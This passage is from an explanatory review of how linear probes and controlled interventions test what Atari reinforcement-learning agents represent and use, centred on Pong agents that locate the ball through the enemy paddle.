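Zhang and colleagues' first probe predicts whether the agent receives a reward in the current frame, and their second predicts which action an expert takes there. Neither needs a map of the console's memory. They expected reward probing to work because a value estimate is a prediction of future reward. Predicting the immediate reward is an easy special case, so an encoder that fails at it probably can't support good value estimates either.

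The frames came from public recordings of a DQN agent's training. Each encoder learned from 1.5 million frames recorded while the agent was still weak. The reward probe used 100,000 frames from an earlier stage, when play was close to random, and the action probe used the last 100,000, when the agent was fully trained. Rewards are rare in the early frames (1.5% of frames in Seaquest and 13.2% in Krull), so a probe that always predicts "no reward" would be highly accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the reward probe by F1 on the frames with a reward.

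The nine games were Amidar, Assault, Asterix, Boxing, Demon Attack, Frostbite, Gopher, Krull and Seaquest. All the encoders were residual networks trained to predict their own vectors for future frames. They differed in training loss, size and the network that made the predictions. The large encoders had about five times as many parameters as the medium ones.

To measure play, Zhang and colleagues froze each encoder and trained the later layers with the Rainbow algorithm for 100,000 steps, which is about two hours of human play. They did this ten times per game. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human play. The table gives the interquartile mean, which is the average after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

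| Encoder size | Agents' score | Reward probe F1 | Action probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.96 | 0.703 | 0.267 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.677 | 0.258 |
| Large | 0.58 | 0.690 | 0.277 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.674 | 0.262 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.634 | 0.232 |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.622 | 0.269 |
| Medium | 0.34 | 0.649 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.562 | 0.244 |
| Medium | 0.24 | 0.527 | 0.248 |

They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

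ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of encoders and d is the difference between an encoder's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the reward probe, the squared differences in the table add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/720 = 0.93. Zhang and colleagues report that the relation is significant at p < 0.001, and they got the same correlation when they probed for reward on the expert's frames instead.

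Action probe scores correlate less strongly with play. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.39 with the interquartile mean and 0.57 with the median. These values match a calculation over seven of the nine encoders in the table. Using all nine gives correlations of 0.53 and 0.63.

A rank correlation doesn't indicate how much better one encoder will be than another. The second and fourth encoders in the table have reward scores only 0.003 apart, but their agents scored 0.83 and 0.50.

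The relation is also much less reliable within a single game. The correlation was significant individually only in Boxing, Seaquest and Assault. In Amidar, the encoder with the worst average reward score produced the best agent (206 points), and the one with the best average reward score produced the second-worst (136 points).

Probing is attractive because it is fast. A probing run took 10 minutes, while training one agent took 8 to 12 hours on the same type of graphics processor. Training ten agents at about ten hours each takes 600 times as long as one probing run, which matches the saving of "up to 600x" that Zhang and colleagues claim. The saving applies only to evaluation, because training an encoder took two to eight days either way.

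### Does the relation hold for other encoders?

*On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied the same two probes to a wider variety of encoders on 26 games. Its method, SimTPR, trains an encoder to predict its next vector, while an extra loss term keeps the features from duplicating one another. Without that term, the vectors tended to collapse into few dimensions.

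The correlation between probe scores and play can be calculated from Lee and colleagues' results table, though they don't calculate it themselves. Across the 11 pre-trained encoders, the rank correlation with play, measured by the interquartile mean, is 0.95 for the reward probe and 0.89 for the action probe. SimTPR trained with action labels came first on both reward probing (0.712) and play (0.500). CURL, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same frame, came last on reward probing (0.525) and second to last on play (0.247).

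This is fairly independent support, since Lee and colleagues trained most of the competing encoders themselves. But the correlation depends on how one averages over games. For the reward probe, it falls to 0.77 with the median and 0.63 with the plain mean. Zhang and colleagues' method ranks first by the plain mean, although it ranked seventh on reward probing, because it did extremely well in a few games, such as Up'n Down, where it scored 6.7 times the human level.

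Part of the correlation may come from encoders that fail. Zhang and colleagues found that one training loss, used alone, led to partial collapse, with an F1 of 0.259 for reward and 0.059 for actions. A position probe should detect such a failure as well as a reward probe does, but whether it could rank encoders that all work is less clear.

### Would position probes predict play as well?

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues applied AtariARI's probes to their encoders in the four games that both benchmarks cover (Boxing, Seaquest, Frostbite and Demon Attack). The rank correlation with play was 0.527 (p = 0.058) for the AtariARI score and 0.782 (significant at the 5% level) for the reward probe.

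With so few encoders, the position probe's correlation of 0.527 with play has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.87, so the true relation could be absent or very strong. This result therefore doesn't show that position probes fail to predict play. It also doesn't show that the reward probe is a better predictor, because the interval for its correlation of 0.782 overlaps most of that range.

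An extra encoder may also have inflated both correlations. Their values are consistent with a ranking of ten encoders, one more than in the table above, and the tenth is probably one that Zhang and colleagues added to a related analysis because it probed poorly. An encoder that comes last in both rankings adds nothing to Σd² but increases n, which raises ρ. If the tenth encoder was last in both, leaving it out would lower the AtariARI correlation to 0.35 and the reward correlation to 0.70.

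More importantly, the test didn't isolate positions. Zhang and colleagues averaged AtariARI's F1 scores over all the label categories in each game. In Boxing, the clock and the boxers' scores form one of three categories, so they count for a third of the average, although an agent hardly needs them to land a punch. The reward probe in Boxing depends on whether a punch lands, and therefore on the boxers' relative positions. An encoder that represents the clock well and the boxers badly, as one contrastive encoder did in the 2019 study, would get a respectable AtariARI score and presumably a poor reward score.

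The scoring was also unfavourable because AtariARI's exact-match probes don't suit the shrunken frames these encoders received. Scores from a regression probe for only the moving objects might correlate better with play.

It might also do worse, because a position probe's score counts an object equally whether or not the agent needs it. A reward probe can instead miss information the agent does need. In Pong, a reward arrives only when the ball gets past a paddle, so a feature that detects a ball at the edge of the screen could be enough for a perfect probe score. The same encoder might have no information about the ball's height in midfield, which the agent needs to return it.

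Results from separate papers also hint that a higher position score does not always go with better play. In the 2019 study, VAE encoders had a lower mean position score than an untrained network. Lee and colleagues' agents nevertheless played better with VAE pre-training, scoring 0.266 compared with 0.161 without pre-training. This is weak evidence because the two VAEs differed in architecture and training frames. Settling the question would require running position probes on Lee and colleagues' encoders.

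The appendix by Zhang and colleagues appears to be the only published test that relates AtariARI scores to Atari returns. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated it, although a similar comparison could easily be in another appendix. A convincing test would need more encoders. It takes about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, which requires a lot of compute if each encoder needs ten agents per game.

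Position probes may be more informative about transfer to other games than about the score in one game. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2024) compared ways of pre-training encoders. Training an encoder to identify objects and follow changes over time improved results across different environments, while training it to fit rewards helped only in environments similar to those used for pre-training. The paper compared training objectives rather than probe scores, but its result suggests that a reward probe and a position probe could favour different encoders, and that the more useful probe could depend on what the encoder is for.

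### What if the agent simply receives the positions?

Another way to test how much object positions help an agent play is to give it the positions directly, without an encoder. Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari to train PPO agents whose input was a list of object coordinates from two frames instead of the image. In eight games, these agents played at least as well as PPO agents trained on pixels.

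So in those games, an agent given only object positions from two frames can play as well as a pixel agent. The second frame also gives it information about velocity, which a probe for position alone doesn't test. The result doesn't show that pixel agents compute the same coordinates, or that they need to.

It also suggests a limit on how much a better encoder could help. If pixel agents struggled mainly because they couldn't find the objects in the picture, giving agents the coordinates should have greatly improved play in every game. With long training, a pixel agent apparently learns to extract what it needs. The large spread in Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that this may not be true after only 100,000 steps.

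Even if OCAtari's coordinates are enough for good play, the features of an encoder with a high probe score may not be, because a high R² can still allow much larger errors than those coordinates contain. Exact coordinates also aren't always in a form that a linear action layer could use. In Freeway, the chicken should wait if a car in the next lane is about to cross its path. The car that matters therefore depends on the chicken's vertical position, and no weighted sum of coordinates can express that. An agent that receives coordinates needs at least one hidden layer to combine them, but an encoder can score perfectly on every position probe without combining the positions this way.

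### When every encoder passes

A position probe can also be too easy a test to rank encoders. In Singh's reproduction of LeWorldModel on a navigation task called TwoRoom, the probe decoded position with an R² of about 0.998, and the scores of two encoders differed by only 0.0006.

This gap is small. For an object that could be anywhere across an Atari screen, an R² of 0.9977 would mean a typical error of 2.2 pixels, and 0.9971 would mean 2.5. An improvement of 0.3 pixels would help in hardly any task. If agents built on these two encoders clearly differed in how well they navigated, the cause would almost certainly be something other than how precisely the encoders represent position.

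The order of the two encoders may not be stable. Singh's test set had about 800 frames, and a different selection of frames or another training run could plausibly reverse a difference of 0.0006. The ranking by probe score would then be random, and its correlation with play would be close to zero even if an agent had to know the position to play well. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem for reward probing. If even an untrained network can separate frames with a reward from those without, all encoders score about the same and the differences between them are random.

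A harder probing task can restore some of the spread in scores. In TwoRoom, a researcher could probe for velocity, or fit the position probe on far fewer labelled frames and compare how many each encoder needs. In Atari, the gap between the scores and the ceiling depends on the game and the object. By 2019, the best encoder trained without labels had already matched the label-trained network in Bowling, so that game can hardly separate good encoders. On small objects, ST-DIM still scored well below the label-trained network, which leaves enough room for differences between encoders to show.

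## Can a probe find an object that the policy ignores?

Yes, and in Pong this can happen in two ways. The representation may contain the ball's position without the policy using it, as in the toy network with two features. Or the representation may lack the ball's position, and the probe may predict it from another object that moves with the ball, such as the computer-controlled paddle, which researchers often call the enemy.

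*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports that agents trained on Pong use the enemy's paddle to decide where to move their own. The study fitted no probes, but we can use its measurements to work out how badly a probe could mislead in Pong.

### How well does the enemy predict the ball?

The game moves the enemy's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between them.

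A probe could predict the ball's height from a network that stores the enemy's height and nothing about the ball, because the two heights are correlated. For a regression with a single input, R² is the squared correlation between that input and the target. The measured correlation of 0.996 therefore gives an R² of 0.992, which is a typical error of 4.1 pixels if heights are spread evenly over 160 pixels. Even a correlation of 0.99 would give an R² of 0.98 and a typical error of 6.5 pixels.

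The ball is 4 pixels high and each paddle is 16, so a paddle centred on the predicted height touches the ball whenever the error is below 10 pixels. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the paddle touches the ball 88% of the time when the typical error is 6.5 pixels and 98% of the time when it is 4.1 pixels.

Watching only the enemy may be enough to win. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a shot is likely to beat the enemy only if the ball hits one of the outer 3 pixels of the paddle, and that the enemy still catches about 22% of those shots. An agent that aimed for the middle of its paddle with an error of 4.1 pixels would hit the ball near an edge by accident about 21% of the time. It would win a point roughly ten times as often as it missed the ball, for a final score of about 21 to 2. With an error of 6.5 pixels, it would win by about 21 to 10. These estimates are rough because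 they assume that the agent can always move its paddle into place in time.

Neither the usual baselines nor a control task would reveal this substitution, so even an R² of 0.97 or 0.98, which probes reached on the simulators IRIS and DIAMOND, wouldn't show that a network represents the ball's height. But the enemy moves only up and down, so its position can't explain a probe's success on the ball's horizontal coordinate.

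AtariARI's exact-match scoring makes it harder for a probe to score well by relying on the enemy to locate the ball. With normally distributed errors of 4.1 pixels, such a probe would predict the ball's exact row in only about 10% of frames.

A researcher can also add a baseline that needs no network, by predicting the ball's RAM label from the enemy's. If this gives an R² of 0.992 and the probe gets 0.996, the probe has explained half of the variance that the enemy leaves unexplained:

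(0.996 − 0.992) / (1 − 0.992) = 0.5

For agents with stacked frames, the baseline should also include the enemy's earlier positions. A paddle that lags behind the ball is usually slightly below it when moving up and slightly above it when moving down, so including the paddle's movement can improve an estimate of the ball's height based on the paddle's position.

The baseline has to come from the same frames as the probe, because the correlation between the ball's height and the enemy's is probably lower in a trained agent's games than in random play. A trained agent wins points with shots that the enemy can't reach, and the two heights differ more during those shots.

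### What happened when the enemy disappeared?

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem using agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A SCoBot receives OCAtari's list of objects instead of the game image. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. PPO then trains a small network to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm called VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, a series of comparisons that a person can follow.

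In a Pong example from the paper, the tree chose its move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the enemy paddle was a more reliable guide than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation fits agents that take images as input better than it fits SCoBots, which got object coordinates from emulator memory.

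The tree imitates the network's choices, but it may not use the same height as the network. The two heights are so similar that a tree could reproduce nearly all of the network's choices with either one, so a tiny difference in fit could decide which one the tree uses.

Delfosse and colleagues therefore made a version of Pong called NoEnemy, in which the enemy is invisible but still plays. They tested agents trained on ordinary Pong. In the ordinary game, their pixel-based PPO agents averaged 16.4 points, and SCoBots with access to the enemy's position averaged 17.2. In NoEnemy, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play, which loses nearly every point. Several DQN agents showed similar drops.

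#### Why didn't importance maps reveal the problem?

An importance map marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For the PPO and DQN agents, these maps highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the enemy. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the maps made the agents seem to act for the right reasons.

The maps correctly marked the enemy as important, but a sensible policy could produce the same map, because a good player might watch the enemy to decide where to aim. A map indicates where the network gets information but not how the network uses it, so the maps couldn't show that the agents were using the enemy to locate the ball.

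If the ball also affected the output, as the maps suggest, it is too strong to say that these agents ignored it. They may have used the ball for some decisions and the enemy for others, or combined the two heights into one estimate.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found a different pattern in a Pong agent that beat the computer in over 95% of games. As the ball approached, the agent's map highlighted little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". The ball stood out only after the agent had hit a winning shot, when neither paddle could affect the outcome. According to the paper, the agent exploited Pong's predictable movements and so hardly needed to watch the ball. This agent may have had a different strategy from the ones that relied on the enemy, or the two methods of making maps may give different results.

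### Did the agents fail because the picture was unfamiliar?

One weakness of NoEnemy as a test is that the agents had always seen a paddle on the left during training, so a screen without one was new to them. A network can respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar screen, so an agent could fail even if it had always located the ball directly. A SCoBot has the same problem when an object is missing from its list, because any distance to that object becomes meaningless.

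A version called LazyEnemy, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of this difficulty. It is part of HackAtari, a package that changes Atari games by overwriting their memory. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the software keeps resetting the enemy's height to its previous value, so the enemy stands still until the agent hits the ball. Every object looks normal, but the enemy's position no longer indicates where the ball is.

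Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained on ordinary Pong, with 30 games for each agent and version. The table gives interquartile means, rounded to whole points. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA learns a policy from many copies of the game at once. The last column shows how much of an agent's advantage over random play remained in LazyEnemy.

| Player | Pong | LazyEnemy | Advantage kept |
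|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 14% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 30% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 7% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 11% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 15% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 90% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | 84% |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 | 82% |
| Human novices | −15 | −12 | 155% |
| Random play | −21 | −21 | |

The DQN agent went from winning about 21 to 2 to losing about 21 to 6. No object was invisible or oddly drawn, so that can't explain the change. LazyEnemy is therefore much better evidence than NoEnemy that these agents relied on the enemy.

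The scene is still somewhat unfamiliar, because in ordinary Pong an agent rarely sees the ball coming towards it while the enemy stands still at a different height. A network could respond badly to this combination even if it had never used the enemy to locate the ball.

#### Could the agents have overfitted to the opponent?

Another explanation is that the agents had learned to beat one particular opponent. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) cites work by Witty and colleagues for the claim that a small change in the opponent's play can confuse a DQN agent, because it has learned the opponent's weaknesses instead of the game's basic skills.

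The failure of the agents' winning shots can't fully explain the losses. An agent loses a point only when the ball gets past its own paddle. If LazyEnemy had only stopped the winning shots from working, the rallies would have become longer, but the agent wouldn't have lost 21 points. It must have failed to return many balls.

An agent that has practised only a narrow range of rallies might also miss balls when a rally takes an unusual course. The scores can't rule this out, though Blüml and colleagues trained their agents with sticky actions, which make a completely memorised routine unlikely. It would help to record where the agent's paddle goes, because it should stop roughly level with the enemy if the agent is copying the enemy, and show no such preference if the agent is just confused. Neither paper reports this measurement.

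The human scores are meant to show that LazyEnemy isn't harder than the original Pong, but they are weak evidence. About eight or nine people played each game, the uncertainty intervals for the two versions overlap widely, and everyone played the original first, so practice could explain the improvement. Still, LazyEnemy shouldn't be harder, since the enemy starts moving later and has to catch up. Several of the agents scored only slightly worse on it than the human novices.

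#### Why did some agents keep playing well?

IMPALA lost only 3 points, so reward-trained pixel agents don't always rely on the shortcut. Its weaker play doesn't explain the small loss, because C51 played even worse and lost 18 points.

PPO lost 33 points, while IMPALA lost 3. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating its policy may help. They also state that IMPALA had a more complex network than all the other agents, but their appendix describes an IMPALA-style encoder for PPO too. If the appendix is right, the type of encoder can't explain the difference. They also had to evaluate IMPALA with different software, which could account for part of it.

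The two PPO agents with masks received pictures of the objects without the background. The enemy's paddle is one of the objects, so it presumably remained in these pictures, but the agents relied on it much less than ordinary PPO did. Either the simpler pictures or the shorter training (40 million frames instead of 200 million) might explain the difference.

### What does retraining without the enemy show?

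Delfosse and colleagues retrained the SCoBots with the enemy removed from their list of objects. These agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, about the same as the SCoBots that had access to the enemy, and could also play NoEnemy.

Retraining therefore shows that an agent can win NoEnemy without information about the enemy, but it doesn't show what information the original agents used. The retrained agents had never received the enemy's position, so hiding the enemy didn't change their input. Their success in NoEnemy therefore isn't evidence that they adapt better to unfamiliar situations.

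The reward may also affect whether the shortcut develops. A random agent needs about 2,230 steps on average to win a point, so an untrained agent gets little guidance. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, agents no longer relied on the enemy, according to the paper. This makes sense because an agent earns less of the new reward by following the enemy than by following the ball, even if their positions differ by only a few pixels.

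HackAtari's "hidden_enemy" option removes the enemy only from OCAtari's list of objects, so the enemy's paddle would still appear in a pixel-based agent's input. The agent's score should therefore stay the same, which could wrongly suggest that the agent doesn't depend on the enemy. Anyone repeating these experiments with HackAtari should check which version they are running.

### Is there independent evidence?

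The NoEnemy and LazyEnemy results both come from teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and the two papers share at least one author. But Blüml and colleagues downloaded the DQN, C51, M-DQN and IMPALA agents from other developers' public collections, so one group's training methods don't explain the drops.

Delfosse and colleagues call the enemy's behaviour and the resulting problem "previously unknown", but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised a similar suspicion. Its agents trained on a custom version of Pong against two computer opponents. One always followed the ball, as the Atari opponent does. The other followed the ball only when it was coming towards the opponent's side, and otherwise moved at random.

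Agents trained against the opponent that always followed the ball learned a better policy and often won with the full 21 points. But the paper suggests that they also used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball and would generalise poorly, so it considers them unsuitable for playing against people. The other opponent's random movements removed this clue just when the agent needed it. Training against that opponent is similar to training on LazyEnemy, and may be a simple way to stop agents from relying on the opponent's paddle.

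### How could a probe tell the ball from the enemy?

A probe trained on ordinary frames can succeed by using either object. To find out which one it uses, a researcher can test it on frames where the two heights are unrelated. Let b be the ball's height, e the enemy's height and ŷ the probe's prediction of the ball's height. On these decoupled frames, the researcher fits

ŷ = αb + βe + c

The prediction follows the ball if α is close to 1 and β is close to 0, and it follows the enemy if α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. With the ball at 60 and the enemy at 140, the probe would predict about 60 in the first case and about 140 in the second.

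Training a new probe on some of the decoupled frames and testing it on the rest is also worthwhile, because the original probe might have used the enemy's height even though the ball's was available. The table shows the expected R² for three representations, assuming that the two heights have the same spread and a correlation of 0.996 in ordinary frames and 0 in decoupled ones.

| The representation contains | Ordinary probe, ordinary frames | Ordinary probe, decoupled frames | New probe, decoupled frames |
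|---|---|---|---|
| The ball's height only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The enemy's height only | 0.992 | about −1 | 0 |
| Both heights, and the probe averages them | 0.998 | 0.5 | close to 1 |

The scores are almost identical on ordinary frames but far apart on decoupled frames. If the probe predicts the enemy's height, its error is b − e. When the heights are unrelated, this error has twice the variance of b, so R² is 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than guessing the mean.

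The last row can result from ridge regression's penalty on large weights. If a representation has one feature for the ball and an equally large one for the enemy, a weight of 1 on the ball feature adds 1² = 1 to the penalty. Splitting the weight into ½ on each feature adds only ½² + ½² = ½ and predicts nearly as well on ordinary frames. An R² of 0.5 on decoupled frames could therefore come from how the researcher fitted the probe. In that case, the new probe would find the ball. If the network had stored only the average of the two heights, the new probe would also reach only 0.5.

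#### Making the decoupled frames

Only some LazyEnemy frames are suitable. The enemy stops at about the height where it hit the ball, so the enemy and ball are at similar heights at first, and their heights stay similar if the ball travels almost horizontally. The researcher should measure the correlation between the two heights in the test frames instead of assuming it is 0.

Another option is to overwrite the enemy paddle's height in memory with a random value. If the agent sees stacked frames, each new height has to stay until every frame in the stack shows it, or the paddle would appear to jump.

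Both methods can produce unusual frames, which might disrupt the agent's representation as a whole. To check for this, the researcher can train another probe for the height of the agent's own paddle and test it on the same decoupled frames. If the paddle probe still works, a failure of the ball probe probably isn't due to general disruption. If both probes fail, the test is inconclusive.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on an Atari agent. Neither Delfosse and colleagues nor Blüml and colleagues fitted position probes. Running it on the public DQN agents would take little work, because the agents need no further training and both the labels and the LazyEnemy software already exist.

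The results could also show where the shortcut arises. If a new probe can't find the ball in the DQN agent's last layer, the encoder has discarded the ball's position. If the probe finds the ball easily but the agent still loses in LazyEnemy, the information reaches the action layer and the policy uses it poorly. Finding out what the policy uses requires intervening on the game or the activations.

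### Which other objects move together?

Couplings like the one in Pong can come from the game's code or from the way the agent plays. A good player's own paddle also follows the ball, in Breakout as well as in Pong. LazyEnemy doesn't break this coupling, so a probe could pass the test with the enemy and still be predicting the ball's height from the agent's own paddle. A complete test has to move both paddles independently of the ball. The coupling also grows stronger as the agent improves, so a probe's score could rise during training even if the encoder gets no better at representing the ball.

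In Space Invaders, the invaders move in formation, so a probe that predicts one invader's position may be using information about any of the others. This matters less than in Pong, because the invaders always stay in formation during normal play. It would matter if a researcher claimed that the network represents each invader separately.

The shields in Space Invaders start each game in the same place and never move, so their horizontal position has no variance and a probe has nothing to predict. A policy can still depend on that position, and agents' scores fall when HackAtari shifts the shields by three pixels.

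An object can also be coupled to a place. Delfosse and colleagues compare Pong with CoinRun, a non-Atari platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents ignored it and ran to the end. A probe for the coin's position, trained on the original levels, could have scored well by locating the end of the level.

RAM labels let the researcher check for such couplings before fitting any probe. The researcher can train a regression to predict each position label from the labels of all the other objects at the current and previous steps. If the regression does almost as well as the probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that the network represents that particular object. A linear regression is enough for Pong, but other couplings may need a small neural network. In Freeway, for instance, the positions of cars that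 cross the screen repeatedly at different steady speeds would be closely but nonlinearly related, because each car jumps back to its starting side. HackAtari has a version of Freeway that stops one car at random, which would provide decoupled frames.

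## What would show that a policy uses an object's position?

The best evidence comes from changing the object's position, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent acts differently. A researcher can either move the object on the screen or edit the network's activations that carry its position.

Watching an agent play isn't enough to show that its policy uses an object's position, even if a simple description fits its moves. *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction* (2017) fitted a short program to a DQN's moves in a single game of Pong and described the agent as a controller that reduces the vertical distance between its paddle and the ball. That may be right, but the enemy's paddle follows the ball so closely that a program that reduces the distance to the enemy's paddle instead might have fitted nearly as well.

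### Moving one object in the game

The emulator makes a controlled test fairly easy to set up. For an agent that plays Pong, a researcher can:

1. pause the game and save its complete state;
2. record the probability that the agent gives to each action;
3. overwrite the byte for the ball's height, so that the ball is 20 pixels higher, and have the emulator redraw the screen;
4. record the probabilities for the new screen;
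5. repeat this from several hundred saved states, and then do the same with the enemy's paddle.

If the agent's action probabilities change when the ball moves and stay the same when the enemy moves, the agent uses the ball's position. This test works even if the agent represents only the distance between the ball and its own paddle, in which case a probe for the ball's height could fail completely.

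If the agent receives four stacked frames, a test that raises the ball has to raise it in all of them. The researcher can rewind the game about a fifth of a second, raise the ball there and replay the same actions. But the enemy will start to follow the moved ball during the replay, so the researcher has to keep resetting the enemy to its recorded heights, or the test will move two objects at once. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally changes something else important.

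Some games also undo edits to an object's position. The enemies in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, seem to follow a fixed list of positions, so if a researcher moves an enemy, it jumps back to the next position on the list. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) had to give the enemies new movement rules before testing how an agent responds to them.

The size of the change in probability depends on how sure the agent was beforehand. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) found that setting individual activations to zero in an agent that plays Minecraft had a meaningful effect only when the agent was uncertain about its action. *Logits*, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, are therefore better to compare. Suppose an agent chooses between up and down, and moving the ball raises the logit for up by 1 relative to the logit for down. If the probability of up was 0.5,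 it rises to 0.73. If it was 0.999, the same change in logits raises it only to 0.9996.

A network's output also shifts slightly when almost any pixels change, so the researcher needs a comparison, such as moving something of similar size that doesn't affect play. One of Atrey and colleagues' experiments shows that the score display isn't always a safe choice for this.

### What did the tests on rebuilt games find?

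Tosch and colleagues rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders from scratch because they considered ALE unsuitable for experiments that resume a game from an edited state. In their version, Toybox, a researcher can pause a game at any point, export and edit its state, and then resume play. Agents trained on Toybox games performed similarly to agents trained on the originals. Toybox includes only the first level of Space Invaders.

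Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to check other researchers' claims based on saliency maps, another name for importance maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. They then ran three case studies on agents trained with A2C, a reward-based method related to PPO.

In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps, typically because the agent died early. So this policy uses the score display, which has no effect on the maze or the enemies. One of their hypotheses is that the agent uses the score to track its progress along a memorised route, since the game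 is deterministic.

The saliency maps looked much the same regardless of the edit. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). The map had highlighted something the agent used, but it didn't show which edits would harm play.

The other two case studies measured saliency instead of actions, so they test the maps more than the policy. In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the wall, which might suggest that the agent aims at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so it depended on the gap's position and not just its presence. In Amidar, they moved enemies closer to the player and further away, and the correlation between distance and saliency stayed within 0.07 of zero for all five enemies. The agent might still avoid nearby enemies,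 because a policy can respond to distance even when distance has no visible effect on its saliency map.

Tosch and colleagues measured behaviour directly by giving a Breakout agent a series of walls, each with one column that was empty except for a single brick. An agent that aims for gaps should have hit that brick first, wherever it was. Instead, the agent hit the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like. When they removed two of the three shields in Space Invaders, the agent kept to its usual places instead of sheltering under the remaining one.

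This last result seems to conflict with HackAtari's, where agents' scores fell when the shields moved three pixels. The agents and game versions differed, but both results could hold for a single agent, because a policy can respond to the exact pixels of a shield without using the shield for protection. The controlled test would detect that response, but judging whether the response makes sense also requires checking which actions change.

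### Does a lower score identify the object responsible?

HackAtari's variations of the original games provide a much broader but less specific test. Blüml and colleagues tested trained agents on about 30 variations of 17 games (the paper gives both 30 and 32). Most of the variations should make the game easier. For example, the cars stand still in Freeway, and the monkeys and their coconuts are gone in Kangaroo.

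In 15 of the games, they compared the agents with people who had just learned the original version. The people did much better on the variation in 11 games and somewhat better in two. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation has a different maze. The agents' scores fell in most games. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, although its average over all the variations stayed above the human level.

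Agents that receive lists of objects or pictures of the objects alone coped well with changes of colour, but all of them too did much worse in most games where the rules or movements changed. The best were the SCoBots, whose decision trees lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Poor vision can't explain the losses of agents that receive exact coordinates. They had the objects' positions, but what they had learned to do with that information no longer worked.

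Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. The human results support this because they make it unlikely that the variations are simply harder, but they don't show what the shortcut is. Stopping every car in Freeway changes both the cars' positions and their motion across the stacked frames. An agent might have been using either, or the rhythm of the gaps between cars. Some variations change only colours, and a drop in performance on those isn't evidence about the use of positions, because every object is where the agent would expect it.

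A score also depends on many decisions. If an agent has to make 50 correct moves in a row, and its accuracy per move falls from 99.9% to 98%, its chance of success falls from 95% to 36%. The first few wrong moves may also lead to screens the agent has never seen, where it fails for reasons unrelated to the edit. Comparing action probabilities on a single edited screen avoids both problems, because no earlier mistakes can affect the result.

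If the score stays steady when information about an object is removed, that doesn't show that the agent ignores the object. An agent that locates the ball using both the ball's height and the enemy's could lose either clue and still play reasonably well.

### Erasing a position from the activations

Moving an object in the game shows whether the whole agent responds to it, but not whether the direction that a probe found plays any part in the response. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations.

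One method is to erase the direction. If a probe predicts the ball's height as w · h + b, the edit is

h' = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

This removes the part of h that lies along w. Since w · h' = 0, the probe now predicts b for every frame. The ball may not be able to have height b, so subtracting the mean activations before fitting the probe is sensible, as this makes b the ball's mean height.

Erasing one direction rarely removes all the information about a property, because a new probe can often find it elsewhere. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what was left until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well the network still performed its task.

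Their network was BERT, a language model that predicts words. When the word was visible in the input, BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before they erased anything. The table gives percentages for four of the properties they erased from its last layer.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Majority guess | Probe accuracy before erasing | Word accuracy after erasing | After removing random directions |
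|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

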